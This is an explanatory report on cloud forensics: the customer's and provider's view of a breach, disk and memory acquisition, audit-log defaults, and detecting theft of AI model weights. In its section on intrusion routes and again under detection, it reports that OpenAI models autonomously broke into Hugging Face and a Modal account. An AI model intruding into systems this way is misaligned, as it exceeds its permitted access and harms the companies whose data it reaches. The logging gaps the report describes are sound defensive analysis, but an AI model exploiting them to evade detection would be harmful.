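# What cloud customers can detect and investigate after a breach, and whether an AI lab would learn that its model weights were stolen

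## What can a cloud customer see, and what can only the provider see?

In cloud computing, a customer (or tenant) rents computers, storage and networks that another company, the provider, owns and runs. The large general providers include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Newer specialist providers, called GPU clouds, mainly rent out machines with the accelerator chips (GPUs) used to train and run AI models. Renting divides the evidence of a break-in between the customer and the provider. The customer can examine the systems it runs on the rented machines and any logs the provider chooses to supply, but only the provider can examine the rest.

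This division affects any business that keeps data in the cloud, and it is especially awkward for AI developers. The valuable part of a trained model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model. A thief can exfiltrate the weights, meaning copy them out of the systems where they are stored, without deleting any files or interrupting any service. The developer learns of the theft only if somebody notices the copying or later finds the copy.

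### The layers of a rented machine

Most rented machines are virtual. The provider's software, called a hypervisor, divides one physical machine (the host) into several virtual machines and keeps them separate, so unrelated customers may share a host. *Acquiring Forensic Evidence from Infrastructure-as-a-Service Cloud Computing* (Dykstra and Sherman, 2012) describes a rented virtual machine as a stack of six layers and explains how an investigator would collect evidence from each.

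The top layer is the application, which is the customer's own program and its data. The customer decides what the program logs and keeps those logs. The next layer down is the guest operating system, which the customer also controls. At this layer, an investigator can list running processes, read files, capture memory and install forensic software remotely.

The customer can see only part of what happens at the virtual disk and the virtual network. It can read everything on its disk and request a snapshot, a copy of the disk at one moment, from the provider's systems. On many clouds, an investigator can restore a snapshot later and study it as though the machine were still running. But the customer cannot see who else has read the underlying physical storage. On the network, it can record the connections its own machines make, but only the provider can capture packets on the physical cables.

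The provider holds the evidence from the hypervisor and every layer below it. A hypervisor can read a virtual machine's memory from outside, which is called introspection. An intruder who controlled the hypervisor could do the same without leaving any sign in the virtual machine's logs, because nothing would have run inside the virtual machine. Below the hypervisor are the host's operating system and hardware, then the building with its door records, cameras and network equipment. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the company's public division of security duties, assigns all these layers to AWS. Customers can read compliance documents about them, but these describe controls in general and can't replace the records of a particular host on a particular night. Even finding out which records exist is difficult. Nextgov's *NIST Calls for Standards to Improve Forensic Capabilities in the Cloud*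 (2020) quotes the US standards agency NIST as calling such details "opaque except through the testimony of representatives of the Provider".

The control plane, which sits beside the stack, consists of the provider's systems that create, change and delete customers' resources and check who may do so. Every order to start a machine, copy a disk or grant a permission passes through it. Providers give each customer an audit log, a record of actions on that customer's account. The U.S. Department of Defense's *CSI CloudTop10 Logs for Effective Threat Hunting* lists the creation of resources and changes to service settings among the events that customers can collect this way. Customers cannot see the control plane's internal workings unless the provider chooses to share them.

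Dykstra and Sherman pointed out that evidence from the guest operating system is only as trustworthy as the hypervisor, host, hardware and network beneath it, since a fault or compromise in any of them could corrupt the evidence. Evidence from lower layers requires less trust, but the customer cannot access those layers.

### How the line moves with the type of service

Customers can rent more than virtual machines. With a bare-metal machine, the customer gets the whole physical computer, without the provider's hypervisor. With a managed service, such as Amazon's S3 storage, the provider also runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer just sends and fetches data.

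| Layer | Virtual machine | Bare-metal machine | Managed storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and data | Customer | Customer | Customer sees its data; provider records who reads it |
| Operating system the customer's work runs on | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Disk and network | Customer in part | Customer for local disks; provider for most of the network | Provider |
| Hypervisor | Provider | None | Provider |
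| Host hardware | Provider | Customer in part | Provider |
| Building and cabling | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Control plane | Provider; customer gets an audit log | Provider; customer gets an audit log | Provider; customer gets an audit log |

Customers can see the most when they rent a bare-metal server, but even then they can't see everything. The provider normally keeps access to a small management processor on the server's circuit board, which it can use to restart the server or install a new operating system. Activity on that processor may leave no trace in the operating system that the customer monitors.

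With managed storage, by contrast, the customer has no guest operating system to search and must rely on the provider's log to learn who read a file. Dhooghe, Park and colleagues found in *Measuring Attack Observability in Cloud Telemetry Logs* that none of the three big clouds records file access by default; the customer has to switch that logging on. For rented machines, the provider may need to log only its infrastructure, leaving customers to log events in their own virtual machines and applications, according to ITU's *Cloud computing*, a standards volume from the UN's telecommunications agency.

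### Three routes to a customer's data

An intruder can come in through the customer's account, through the provider's systems, or from another tenant's machine. Each route leaves traces in a different place.

Breaches of the customer's account begin with a stolen password or key, or with a flaw in the customer's own software. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* reported such a breach by OpenAI models. The models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and had also got into a customer account on the cloud platform Modal. An intruder with valid credentials looks like the customer to the control plane, so the intruder's commands appear in the customer's audit log and its programs run on machines that the customer can inspect. Breaches of this kind leave the customer the most evidence to investigate.

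Dhooghe and colleagues measured how much customers can see by carrying out 35 types of attack on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, running each ten times, and comparing the logs with those from the same resources without an attack. The default logs reflected 45 to 48 percent of the attacks. With additional logs switched on, the share rose to between 65 and 88 percent, depending on the cloud. Only 30 percent of attacks involving virtual machines were visible on AWS and 40 percent on Azure, and the additional logs did not help on either. Even when such an attack showed up, the entries usually recorded access to the machine but not what the intruder did there.

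In this study, "visible" means that researchers who knew what they had done could find a matching difference in the logs. A security team without that knowledge will notice less. But a real intrusion usually involves several steps, any of which might leave a trace, and a customer can also run its own monitoring inside the guest.

A provider-side breach is an intrusion into systems that the provider controls and the customer cannot inspect. In November 2026, attackers used a previously unknown flaw in the build infrastructure of Railway, a cloud hosting firm, to take customers' cloud credentials and keys to AI services. The stolen keys were then used to run up roughly $740,000 in AI charges, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent*. Customers could see the later use of the keys on their own accounts, but not the theft itself,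 which happened inside Railway's systems.

Sometimes an intruder starts in the provider's systems and then moves up into the customer's. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, rents some of its development machines from a cloud provider that was attacked on October 23, 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a day later the intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks' machines and ran an unauthorised workload on them. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). The workload ran in layers that Fireworks could inspect. If the intruder had stayed on the provider's host and copied a disk from there, Fireworks' own machines might have held no evidence of it. The percentages from Dhooghe and colleagues don't apply here, because their study assumes that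 the attacker has no access to the provider's systems and that the logs are accurate.

The remaining route is an attack from another customer's virtual machine on the same host. *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture* (Herman, Iorga and colleagues, 2024) lists malware that circumvents the isolation between virtual machines as an obstacle to cloud investigations. Such an attacker might break out of its own virtual machine into the hypervisor, or it might infer the victim's secrets from shared hardware, for instance by timing the processor's cache. Either way, the traces are on the host and in the attacker's virtual machine, which the victim cannot inspect. If the attack comes over the network instead, the victim can log the traffic as it would any outsider's. A bare-metal customer shares its host with no other customers, so it largely avoids this problem.

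### Detection and forensics

Detection means learning that something happened, while forensics establishes what happened, when, and how much the intruder took. Herman and colleagues define forensics as applying science and technology to digital artifacts "to establish facts and evidence". One odd login can be enough to detect an intrusion, but a forensic account needs logs that go back to the start of the intrusion and cover every system it touched. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) describes determining an incident's magnitude as "often one of the most challenging aspects of incident response".

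Hugging Face caught an intruder itself but still could not see everything about the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators went on to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. They knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but did not know which model powered it until OpenAI identified the model.

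The gap can determine whether a developer learns that its weights were stolen. A login alert shows that someone got in, but to find out whether they took the weights, the developer needs a record of which files the intruder read and how much data went out.

Fireworks' statements changed in this way. After finding misuse of its internal credentials on October 6, it first said that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. Its November 9 update, summarised by David (2026) in *Fireworks AI Breach*, said that datasets and incomplete model weights from a limited set of accounts had been accessed. The change may be partly due to the second intrusion, which took place after the first statement. The published summaries do not show which intrusion reached the weights. A customer who read only the October statement would have believed that its models had not been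 accessed.

### Where the weights are

A developer that trains and serves a model on rented machines has many copies of its weights, including some that the developer can see and others that only the cloud provider can see.

During training, the cluster regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Checkpoints usually go to managed storage or a shared file system. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up about two terabytes, and a training run may leave many checkpoints. An intruder with the right key can read them without accessing a training machine. In managed storage, the main evidence of this is a data event, which is a log entry for reading or writing stored content. These entries exist only if the customer has enabled them.

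While a model trains or answers questions, its weights are also in GPU memory, typically spread over several chips because a large model does not fit on one. The customer can monitor which of its own programs use that memory, but on a virtual machine it cannot monitor the hypervisor or the host.

Once the model is in service, inference servers hold the weights and answer users' requests. A popular model needs many groups of these servers, each with a complete copy of the weights, perhaps in several regions or with more than one provider. Each group is another place to monitor, and what the developer can see may differ by provider.

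Backups and snapshots are easy to overlook as copies of a model's weights. If an inference server keeps the weights on its disk, a snapshot of that disk contains them too. An intruder who controls the account can create such a snapshot and copy it elsewhere. The request goes through the control plane and should appear in the audit log, but monitoring software inside the server may not detect anything unusual.

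In the Fireworks breach, an intruder got into a company that held its customers' weights. It is unclear what "incomplete" means here. A checkpoint from the middle of training can often run, though less well than the finished model, while a fragment of a file may be useless.

### Three ways to learn of a theft

A victim's own monitoring is the fastest way to learn of a breach when it works. Uber's failed when an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials on October 7 to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. By David's account, Uber's alerts never fired because the credentials were genuine. Stolen weights also don't produce the unexpected charges that expose many other thefts, because they run on the thief's machines. Criminals who steal keys to AI services, by contrast, run up charges on the victim's account, in some cases more than $100,000 in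 a day, as Greig reports from Google's incident responders.

Uber found out through a notice on October 9 from Fireworks, which was in the provider's position. NIST points out that a provider may detect malicious activity sooner than its customers because it can correlate events across all of them. But the provider must notice the intrusion before it can tell customers, and NIST also warns organisations to plan for a compromise of the provider.

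A breach can also come to light from outside the customer and the provider, through a public leak, a tip from the police, or a message from another company that has found something on its own systems. NIST advises organisations to set up a way for third parties to report incidents and to take such reports seriously.

The victim stays ignorant only if all three fail. That sounds reassuring, and the arithmetic shows why it may not be. Let *M*, *N* and *O* stand for the failure of monitoring, of notice and of outside signals. Then

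P(ignorance) = P(*M*) × P(*N* given *M*) × P(*O* given *M* and *N*).

Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring, notice and outside signals each fail half the time. If the failures are independent, the victim doesn't learn of the breach in one case out of eight. Now suppose that notice fails 80 percent of the time when monitoring has failed, and that outside signals fail 90 percent of the time when both monitoring and notice have failed. The chance that the victim doesn't learn of the breach rises to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36 percent, even though each source still fails half the time overall.

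There is good reason to expect some dependence of this kind, because the audit log that a customer searches is the provider's product, and the provider's investigators often start from the same records. If nobody recorded the reading of a checkpoint, both the customer and the provider may miss it. An intruder who has altered logs inside the provider's systems can mislead both. Uber's case went better because Fireworks had separate evidence, the misuse of its own internal credentials, which it could find without Uber's alerts. Outside signals depend least on logs, since a leaked model is public whether or not anyone recorded the theft. But a developer who receives a tip still needs the logs to work out how the weights were taken and what else was taken with them, and by then the provider may have deleted the relevant entries.

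## Why is evidence hard to collect from a rented machine?

Logs may show that an intruder reached a machine, but investigators usually need the contents of its disk and memory to work out what happened there. They call copying this evidence "acquisition", and a proper one produces a copy that others can later check for alterations.

When a company owns the computer, an investigator can unplug the network cable, take out the disk and copy it through a write blocker, a device that prevents any change to the disk. A cloud customer has no physical access to the machine, so it must request copies through the provider's software and gets only the kinds of copy that the software can make.

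### NIST's list of obstacles

In June 2014 a NIST working group published a draft list of 65 obstacles to forensic work in the cloud. The final version, *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Science Challenges* (IR 8006), by Herman, Iorga and colleagues (2020), lists 62. Herman and colleagues explain in their 2024 reference architecture that they dropped three they had come to consider obsolete.

The group sorted the challenges into nine categories: architecture, data collection, analysis, anti-forensics (techniques for misleading investigators), incident first responders, role management, law, standards and training. Some challenges, such as issuing a subpoena without knowing where the data is physically stored, mainly concern police and courts, but others affect any customer that wants to understand a breach.

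Evidence in memory disappears when a machine stops, and an investigator cannot copy everything in a large system that keeps changing. *Decoding the NIST Cloud Computing Forensics Reference Architecture*, a commentary by the security vendor Cado Security, notes that data from a virtual machine may remain available for only a limited time after the customer gives the machine up, which resembles what Cado's customers describe.

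The customer depends on the provider's staff as first responders, because only they can act quickly on the host. The customer has to trust their competence as well as their honesty. Even willing staff may have little evidence to hand over. Hypervisors from different manufacturers define and log events differently, and some events go unlogged, according to Knowt's *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Science Challenges NIST.IR.8006*, a set of study notes on the NIST report. The notes also describe the use of hypervisor logs as poorly understood.

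NIST's group also observed that a provider's record-keepers often don't know what records exist, and added that "companies benefit from not keeping such records", in a passage that Nextgov quotes. Martin Herman, who co-wrote the report, told Nextgov that a provider with better records and better-informed staff might have to find and process more evidence whenever somebody asked for it, which would take staff and computing time. Herman thought common standards would reduce this burden because outside investigators could then do more of the work.

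This argument about incentives does not show that any particular provider discards records to avoid requests. Providers also have a reason to keep records, because their own security teams need them. But a provider that keeps records for its own use does not need to organise them for a customer's investigator.

In the 2024 reference architecture, SP 800-201, Herman and colleagues then asked which parts of a cloud system each challenge affects. They took 347 functions, ranging from authorisation services to clear-desk policies, from an existing security architecture by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. They paired each function with each of the 62 challenges and recorded a yes or a no for all 21,514 pairs.

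The group first classified each challenge and each function as technical or non-technical. For each cell, it then asked whether overcoming the challenge would make a forensic investigation of that function easier, leaving all other functions aside. A mismatched pair normally got an immediate no, unless the challenge needed a solution of the same kind as the function. The group wanted to limit the number of yeses. Better training, for instance, would help investigators almost everywhere, but a system's designer could not tell where to start from a yes in almost every row.

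The answers are the group's judgement, and a yes does not indicate how much easier an investigation would become. Herman and colleagues expect methods for measuring the effect to come later, and they encourage users to replace functions and challenges that don't suit their own systems. They also consider challenges that affect a few functions more serious than those that affect most of them, because they think a narrow problem bears more directly on the functions it affects. A customer might disagree, since dependence on the provider's cooperation can affect nearly every function and still stop an investigation.

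The table is most useful as a checklist. One of the group's examples is an intruder who deletes the log entries that record the intrusion. A customer that anticipates this can use a tool that signs digests of its log files, so that it can detect later changes.

### Copying a machine, step by step

Suppose a developer finds an unknown program running on one of its inference servers, a rented virtual machine. The investigators want to isolate the server, copy its disk and memory, collect network records, and then hash and document all of it.

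The developer can isolate the server without help by using the control plane to change the firewall rules so that only the investigators can connect. It also has to remove the server from any automatic scaling, because scaling software routinely deletes servers that stop responding or are no longer needed. On some clouds, a new firewall rule doesn't cut connections that are already open, so the intruder may keep a session for a while. An intruder who loses the connection will probably realise why, and may have left a program behind to erase traces.

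Only the provider can preserve the host. The customer cannot stop other tenants' machines from running on it and overwriting whatever the intruder left in its memory. The provider may also move the customer's virtual machine to another host during maintenance, leaving any traces behind on the old one.

Shutting the server down would isolate it completely, but it would also destroy evidence. The customer would lose everything in memory and on any temporary disks, which are physically inside the host. Large GPU machines often come with terabytes of temporary disk, a convenient place to keep weights for fast loading. Some machines also stop without the customer deciding to stop them. Customers who rent spare capacity at a discount, for example, accept that the provider can take it back at short notice.

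The customer requests a snapshot of the main disk, which the provider's storage system can make while the server keeps running. Dykstra and Sherman described two ways to get a usable copy of a disk on Amazon's cloud. An investigator can create a new virtual disk from the snapshot, attach it read-only to a clean machine and make an image file there. Or they can detach the suspect disk itself, attach it to the clean machine and copy it block by block. Either copy contains what the operating system had already written to that disk, so it may miss very recent changes that were still in memory. The snapshot also doesn't include temporary disks.

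Memory is harder to copy, because the customer normally has to run a capture program inside the suspect machine. That program overwrites a little of the memory it is meant to preserve. Other programs keep running during the capture, so the beginning of the copy is older than the end. A large GPU server can have two terabytes of ordinary memory, and copying it at one gigabyte per second would take more than half an hour. *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps* (2025) measures the resulting errors.

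Malicious software can also interfere with a program that copies memory, either by intercepting its requests and returning forged data or by cleaning up areas of memory before the program reaches them. *UEFI Memory Forensics* (2025) concludes that no purely software-based method can guarantee a reliable copy, although memory analysis remains one of the most effective techniques investigators have. On a machine it owned, a company could try reading the memory through a hardware port. In the cloud, the nearest equivalent is introspection through the hypervisor, which needs the provider's help.

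Which network records are available after a breach depends heavily on what logging the customer had already turned on. Flow records list which addresses exchanged data, when, and how many bytes they sent. For a suspected theft of weights, the byte counts may be the most useful part. After discovering the intrusion, a customer can often start copying all of the machine's traffic, but only from that point on. According to Nextgov, NIST's group made the general point that investigators cannot seize data that nobody stored, and can collect it only by placing sensors in the live system. The provider may have its own flow records from the physical network, which the customer would have to request.

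Finally, the investigators calculate a hash of each item. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. They also begin a chain of custody, a chronological record of who had access to the evidence and what each person did with it. In the cloud, this record should include the account and region the evidence came from, the commands that produced each copy, and the time zone of each log. Clocks need particular attention, according to Knowt's notes. If the server's clock differs from the provider's by three minutes, an investigator may wrongly conclude that the intruder copied a file before logging in.

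The customer can document how it handles a copy from the moment it receives it, but not what happened inside the provider's storage system before that. The hash helps less with that earlier period than it may seem to.

### What the hash of a snapshot proves

With a physical disk, the investigator hashes the original, copies it, and hashes the copy. If the hashes match, the copy is complete and accurate, and anyone with access to the original can repeat the check.

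In the cloud there is an extra step in the middle. Let *D* be the contents of the virtual disk at the moment of the snapshot, *S* the snapshot that the provider's system makes, and *C* the copy in the investigator's laboratory. The investigator can read the snapshot and calculate *H*(*S*), then calculate *H*(*C*). If

*H*(*C*) = *H*(*S*),

the laboratory copy matches the snapshot. To show that the snapshot matches the disk, the investigator would also need *H*(*D*), and only the provider's systems were in a position to calculate it. If the storage system omitted a block, or an intruder inside the provider altered one, the hashes of *S* and *C* would still agree.

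Calculating *H*(*D*) from inside the running server doesn't solve this. The disk keeps changing during the calculation, and the operating system that reads it may be compromised. If the investigator detaches the disk and reads it from a clean machine, the data still comes through the provider's storage system.

A virtual disk also rarely corresponds to one physical disk. The provider may spread the virtual disk's blocks over many drives, keep duplicates and store other customers' data beside them. A hash of one of those drives would cover the wrong data and would change whenever another customer saved a file to that drive.

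When Dykstra and Sherman did their experiments, they could not use a hardware write blocker, and Amazon supplied no checksums of the disks in its cloud. The two researchers predicted that examiners and jurors would probably not accept evidence without a hash of the original, but they are computer scientists, and courts do not all apply the same standard. These limits matter most to a developer that wants to prosecute a thief. A developer that only wants to know whether its weights were stolen can use weaker evidence, for example by checking whether the snapshot, the audit log and the network records are consistent.

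### Tests of cloud acquisition

Dykstra and Sherman tested whether investigators' usual tools work on a public cloud. They rented a Windows virtual machine with a 30-gigabyte disk from Amazon, set up a web server on it, created pages and deleted files. They then staged a break-in through a flaw in the web software. They did the same on an ordinary workstation for comparison. Then they tried to collect the evidence by several methods.

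| Method | Evidence | Hours | What the investigator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial forensic program inside the virtual machine | Disk and memory | 12 | The machine's operating system and every layer below it |
| Memory-capture program inside the virtual machine | Memory | 2 | The same |
| Copying the virtual disk from a separate machine | Disk | 14 | The separate machine's operating system and every layer below it |
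| Forensic program injected through the hypervisor | Disk | 1 | The hypervisor and every layer below it |
| Amazon's export service, which sent the data by post | Disk | 120 | Amazon's technician, hardware and software |

All the methods produced evidence. The commercial programs, EnCase and FTK, recovered a correct timeline of the activity, including the pages the researchers had created and deleted, and nothing about the virtual environment gave reason to doubt the result. Dykstra and Sherman tested the injection through the hypervisor on a small private cloud they ran themselves, because Amazon's customers can't access the hypervisor. This was also the only test in which they could compare the hash of the copy with that of the original disk.

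Despite this success, Dykstra and Sherman advised against using the commercial programs remotely in the cloud, because the investigator would have to trust too many layers. They preferred collecting evidence through the management plane, the part of the control plane through which customers send commands. An investigator could use it to download disk images and logs on demand, without relying on the operating system that the intruder had compromised.

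The test conditions made the investigator's job easier in some ways. The machine still existed, it was tiny by the standards of AI work, and the researchers assumed that Amazon supplied correct data. Downloads averaged 2.5 gigabytes per hour, and at that rate two terabytes of model weights would have taken 800 hours, or more than a month. Networks are far faster now, but copying an AI developer's storage out of the cloud can still be slow and expensive, so it often makes more sense to analyse the snapshot on another rented machine near the data.

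A year later, Dykstra and Sherman (2013) built FROST, a set of tools for the kind of evidence collection they had recommended. It worked with OpenStack, open-source software for running a cloud. Customers and investigators could use FROST to collect virtual disks, records of commands to the cloud, and firewall logs through the management plane. They didn't have to contact the provider's staff for each request or trust the guest operating system.

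FROST returned evidence with hashes and stored its logs in hash trees. To build a hash tree, the software hashes each log entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. An investigator who knows the root can check a single entry in a log of a million using only about 20 other hashes, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

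The method can detect changes made to an entry after it was added to the tree, but not an entry that was false from the start. Dykstra and Sherman assumed a trustworthy provider, so FROST would help most against an intruder in the customer's virtual machine. An intruder who controlled the management plane could feed false information into the tools. FROST also didn't collect memory, and customers could use FROST only if their provider had installed it.

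### Deleted, encrypted and shared data

Deleting a file on an ordinary computer usually removes only the pointers to it. The data stays on the disk until something overwrites it, as Herman explained in Nextgov's *Cloud Computing Stymies Digital Forensics Investigations* (2014). Investigators can therefore often recover files that an intruder deleted.

Investigators may be able to recover deleted files in the cloud as long as the virtual disk exists, because its blocks still belong to the customer and a snapshot may include the files' remains. If the customer or the intruder deletes the virtual disk, its blocks return to a pool that the provider shares among customers. Jackson, Austin and colleagues (2016), in *Challenges in Recovering Deleted Data in the Cloud*, warned that another user may then overwrite the data very quickly. The customer may not know which resources it had been using.

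Other copies of deleted data may exist because cloud systems duplicate data and move it between servers. But only the provider can look for them, and it has good reason to make deleted data unreadable. Blanking a block before reassigning it protects the old customer's secrets from the new one, but also destroys any evidence the block contained.

An intruder with control of a developer's account could start a virtual machine in it, copy a checkpoint to the machine, send the checkpoint out, and delete the machine with its disk. The audit log should show that the machine existed and for how long. The commands the intruder ran on it and any list of the files it sent would probably be gone. Dykstra and Sherman left this situation out of their experiments, though they noted that providers would have to log data proactively to deal with it.

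Investigators cannot read a copy of an encrypted disk without the key. If the provider's storage system encrypts the disk, its snapshots are normally encrypted too, and the investigators need permission to use the key. If somebody deletes that key, every copy becomes unreadable, including the snapshots. If the customer's own operating system encrypts the disk, the provider sees only encrypted data and cannot decrypt it. In that case the key is often in the running server's memory, which is another reason to capture memory before shutting the server down.

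Other customers' privacy limits what the provider can hand over. A full copy of a host's memory could contain the secrets of every tenant on that host. NIST's group lists the problem of reaching one tenant's data without breaching other tenants' confidentiality. The provider has to either refuse or select the relevant part, and the victim cannot check the selection. This limit matters most when the attack came from a neighbouring virtual machine, because the best evidence then belongs to another customer. The provider can examine that evidence and report its conclusions, but it may need a court order before it can share the data itself.

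### GPU memory and returned machines

A GPU has its own memory, which disk snapshots and ordinary memory captures don't include. Besides the weights, this memory may hold the requests that a model is processing, or an intruder's program. Balzarotti, Di Pietro and Villani (2015) studied malware on a family of Intel GPUs and found that it could hide some of its behaviour by moving computation to the GPU. Investigators could sometimes find what they needed in the computer's main memory, but in other cases they needed the GPU's memory.

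That memory is hard to examine. It has no file system, and Zhang et al. reported that existing tools for ordinary memory could not reveal anything stored there. The manufacturer can help. The creator of one forensic contest worked with NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, to obtain a tool for copying memory from one of its GPUs, according to Andrew (@attrc), who announced the contest in a message to users of Volatility, a memory-analysis program.

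*A step in a new direction* (Bowen, Case and colleagues, 2024) presents tools that search the computer's main memory for data structures that NVIDIA's driver leaves there, and show which processes have used the GPU. The tools do not recover what was in the GPU's memory, but a list of processes may be more useful to an AI developer. Finding weights on an inference server is not evidence of a breach, because they are supposed to be there, but an unfamiliar process that used the GPU suggests that somebody else ran a program on it, as the intruder did at Fireworks.

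*SoK* (2026), a survey of techniques for obstructing forensic work, says that GPUs have received little research attention so far, although AI is making them more important targets. But it cites one project that extends the existing methods and sets out a procedure for investigating GPUs.

Once a customer gives a GPU back, it can no longer read whatever remains in the memory. Most of what researchers know about leftover GPU data comes from studies of how one user could steal another's. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a simple test with two programs. A "writer" repeatedly puts known values into local memory, a small working area on the chip, and a "listener" reads the same kind of memory without clearing it first. If the listener finds the known values, the GPU has leaked data between programs. The test found leaks on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and earlier research had found leaks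 on NVIDIA's.

Such leaks needed only ordinary user access, according to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey of GPU security, but manufacturers have since patched many of them. The patches leave even less for an investigator to find. Even before them, the next user of the GPU was in the best position to recover leftover data, and would have been more likely to steal it than to report it.

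A customer renting a bare-metal machine has more options before returning it. The customer can restart the server from clean forensic software and copy the local disks directly, although restarting loses the contents of memory. The customer usually cannot take a snapshot of those disks, because they are inside the server rather than in the provider's storage system. The server also has no hypervisor through which anyone could read its memory while it runs.

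After a customer returns a server, how much evidence survives depends on how the provider prepares it for the next customer. There seems to be no published test of this. The closest research concerns memory that passes from one program to another. *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (2024) reports that operating systems on ordinary cloud servers erase pages of memory before reassigning them, while the software interfaces for GPUs often don't. This doesn't show what happens when a whole server passes to a new customer. A careful provider will wipe the disks and restart the machine, so customers should assume they have lost any evidence they didn't copy before returning it.

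### What providers offer now

The big cloud providers have adopted part of what Dykstra and Sherman recommended. Customers of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud can create disk snapshots through the control plane and give a separate investigation account access to them. AWS also lets customers read a snapshot's blocks directly, with a checksum for each, and list the blocks that differ between two snapshots. An investigator can use that list to find what changed on a disk during an intrusion without reading the whole disk. The checksums confirm that the blocks arrived intact, but they don't prove that the snapshot matched the original disk.

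Collecting memory generally remains the customer's job. *Digital Forensics Round-Up, October 29 2025* (Forensic Focus, 2025) summarises an article in which security specialists describe how automation has made memory analysis practical across large organisations, and connect it to the monitoring programs that many companies already run on every machine. A customer can use these programs in the cloud too, but they run inside the guest, where an intruder may interfere with them. Google offers a service that scans virtual machines' memory from the hypervisor for certain kinds of malware. It can alert the customer to malware it detects, but it doesn't give the investigator a copy of the memory to examine.

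For some investigations, the cloud is now better than owned hardware. Though concerned about trust, Dykstra and Sherman called snapshots a "powerful new option" because they let an investigator build up a historical record of a machine. Herman and colleagues also list more effective incident response as a benefit of cloud computing. A customer can use one script to snapshot hundreds of servers in several countries, without sending anyone to a data centre or taking the servers out of service. The customer can then test a theory on one copy and start again from another if the test goes wrong.

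Central logs also help. A cloud provider keeps the audit log on its own systems, where an intruder who controls only one virtual machine normally cannot change it. When a company owns its servers, the only log may be on the server that the intruder broke into, and the intruder may have erased it.

These benefits are greatest when the intruder has broken into a virtual machine but doesn't control the customer's account. An intruder with administrator rights to the account can delete its snapshots and encryption keys. Investigators therefore try to quickly copy the snapshots, and a key that can decrypt them, to an account that the stolen credentials can't reach.

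## What do cloud audit logs record, and what do they leave out?

Investigators copy disks and memory after a breach, but the provider writes the audit log during the breach. How much the log contains depends largely on settings the customer chose, or never looked at, months earlier.

### One read, from request to log entry

Suppose an inference server loading its model, or a thief's program using a stolen key, reads a checkpoint file from Amazon's S3 storage. Either one sends a GetObject command, which names the file and its bucket (the container that holds it) and includes a signature proving that the sender has the key. An AWS server checks the signature and the user's permissions, then sends the data. S3 reports the request to CloudTrail, AWS's audit log service, which writes an entry if the customer has switched on data events for that bucket.

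A sample AWS log entry for a GetObject request contains the user's name, the access key's identifier, the time, the file's name, and the internet address and program the request came from. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2*, a guide for security investigators, entries also show whether the user signed in with a second factor and whether the request failed.

The time in a CloudTrail record comes from the AWS server that handled the request, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. An intruder therefore can't falsify it by resetting the clock on a virtual machine. The time marks the end of the request, so a large download may have started some minutes earlier.

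The guide for investigators is less clear about whether log entries record how much data each request transferred. It lists byte counts among the details that entries leave out, but says they might be available for some operations, including GetObject. One of its sample searches adds up the gigabytes that each user downloaded. Byte counts matter because a program can request just part of a file, so a thief who accessed a checkpoint may have copied only a small part of the model.

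An entry identifies the key used to make a request but not the person using it. The program that sends the request supplies its own name and can supply a false one. The IP address may belong to a machine that the intruder rented for a day, or to one of the customer's own servers that the intruder is using. Google replaces the address with a generic label if the request came from another organisation's virtual machine on Google's cloud and that machine has no external address, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. On any of these clouds, an entry for a read can't show what the program did with the data afterwards.

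If the request came from a different AWS account, CloudTrail sends an entry to both that account and the bucket's owner, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. The owner's entry includes the other account's number, which the owner can give to AWS or the police.

CloudTrail usually delivers log entries within about five minutes, as compressed files in a bucket the customer chooses. AWS calls this "best-effort" delivery and advises investigators to search two days' files when an event happened near midnight. Five minutes is fast enough for most investigations, but a thief with a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could download two terabytes of weights in under three minutes. According to AWS, the log files stay in the bucket until the customer deletes them or sets a rule to delete them.

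### What the three large providers log by default

This read produced an entry only because the customer had switched on data events. Without that setting, an AWS customer has only the event history, which AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes as an unalterable record of the past 90 days of management events. Management events are actions such as creating a server or changing a permission. The history doesn't include data events, and each search covers only one account and one region.

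Azure's equivalent is the activity log. According to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, entries appear 3 to 20 minutes after the event, and the log usually leaves out read operations. An intruder who only looked through a list of the customer's servers would probably leave no entry. The activity log is also the only place where Azure stores the name of whoever created a resource. Azure keeps entries for 90 days, after which a customer that hasn't exported the log can no longer find out who created an unfamiliar machine.

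Google Cloud has four kinds of audit log. Admin Activity logs record changes that users make, and System Event logs record changes that Google's own systems make. Customers can't turn off either one. Policy Denied logs, which are on by default, list requests that Google refused because they broke a security policy. Data Access logs record reads and writes of stored data and reads of settings. Because these logs can become very large, Google leaves them off by default for every service except BigQuery, its data-analysis service.

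| Provider | Logged by default | Customer must switch on | Default retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Management events | Reads and writes of stored files | 90 days for the event history; no limit for log files delivered to the customer's bucket |
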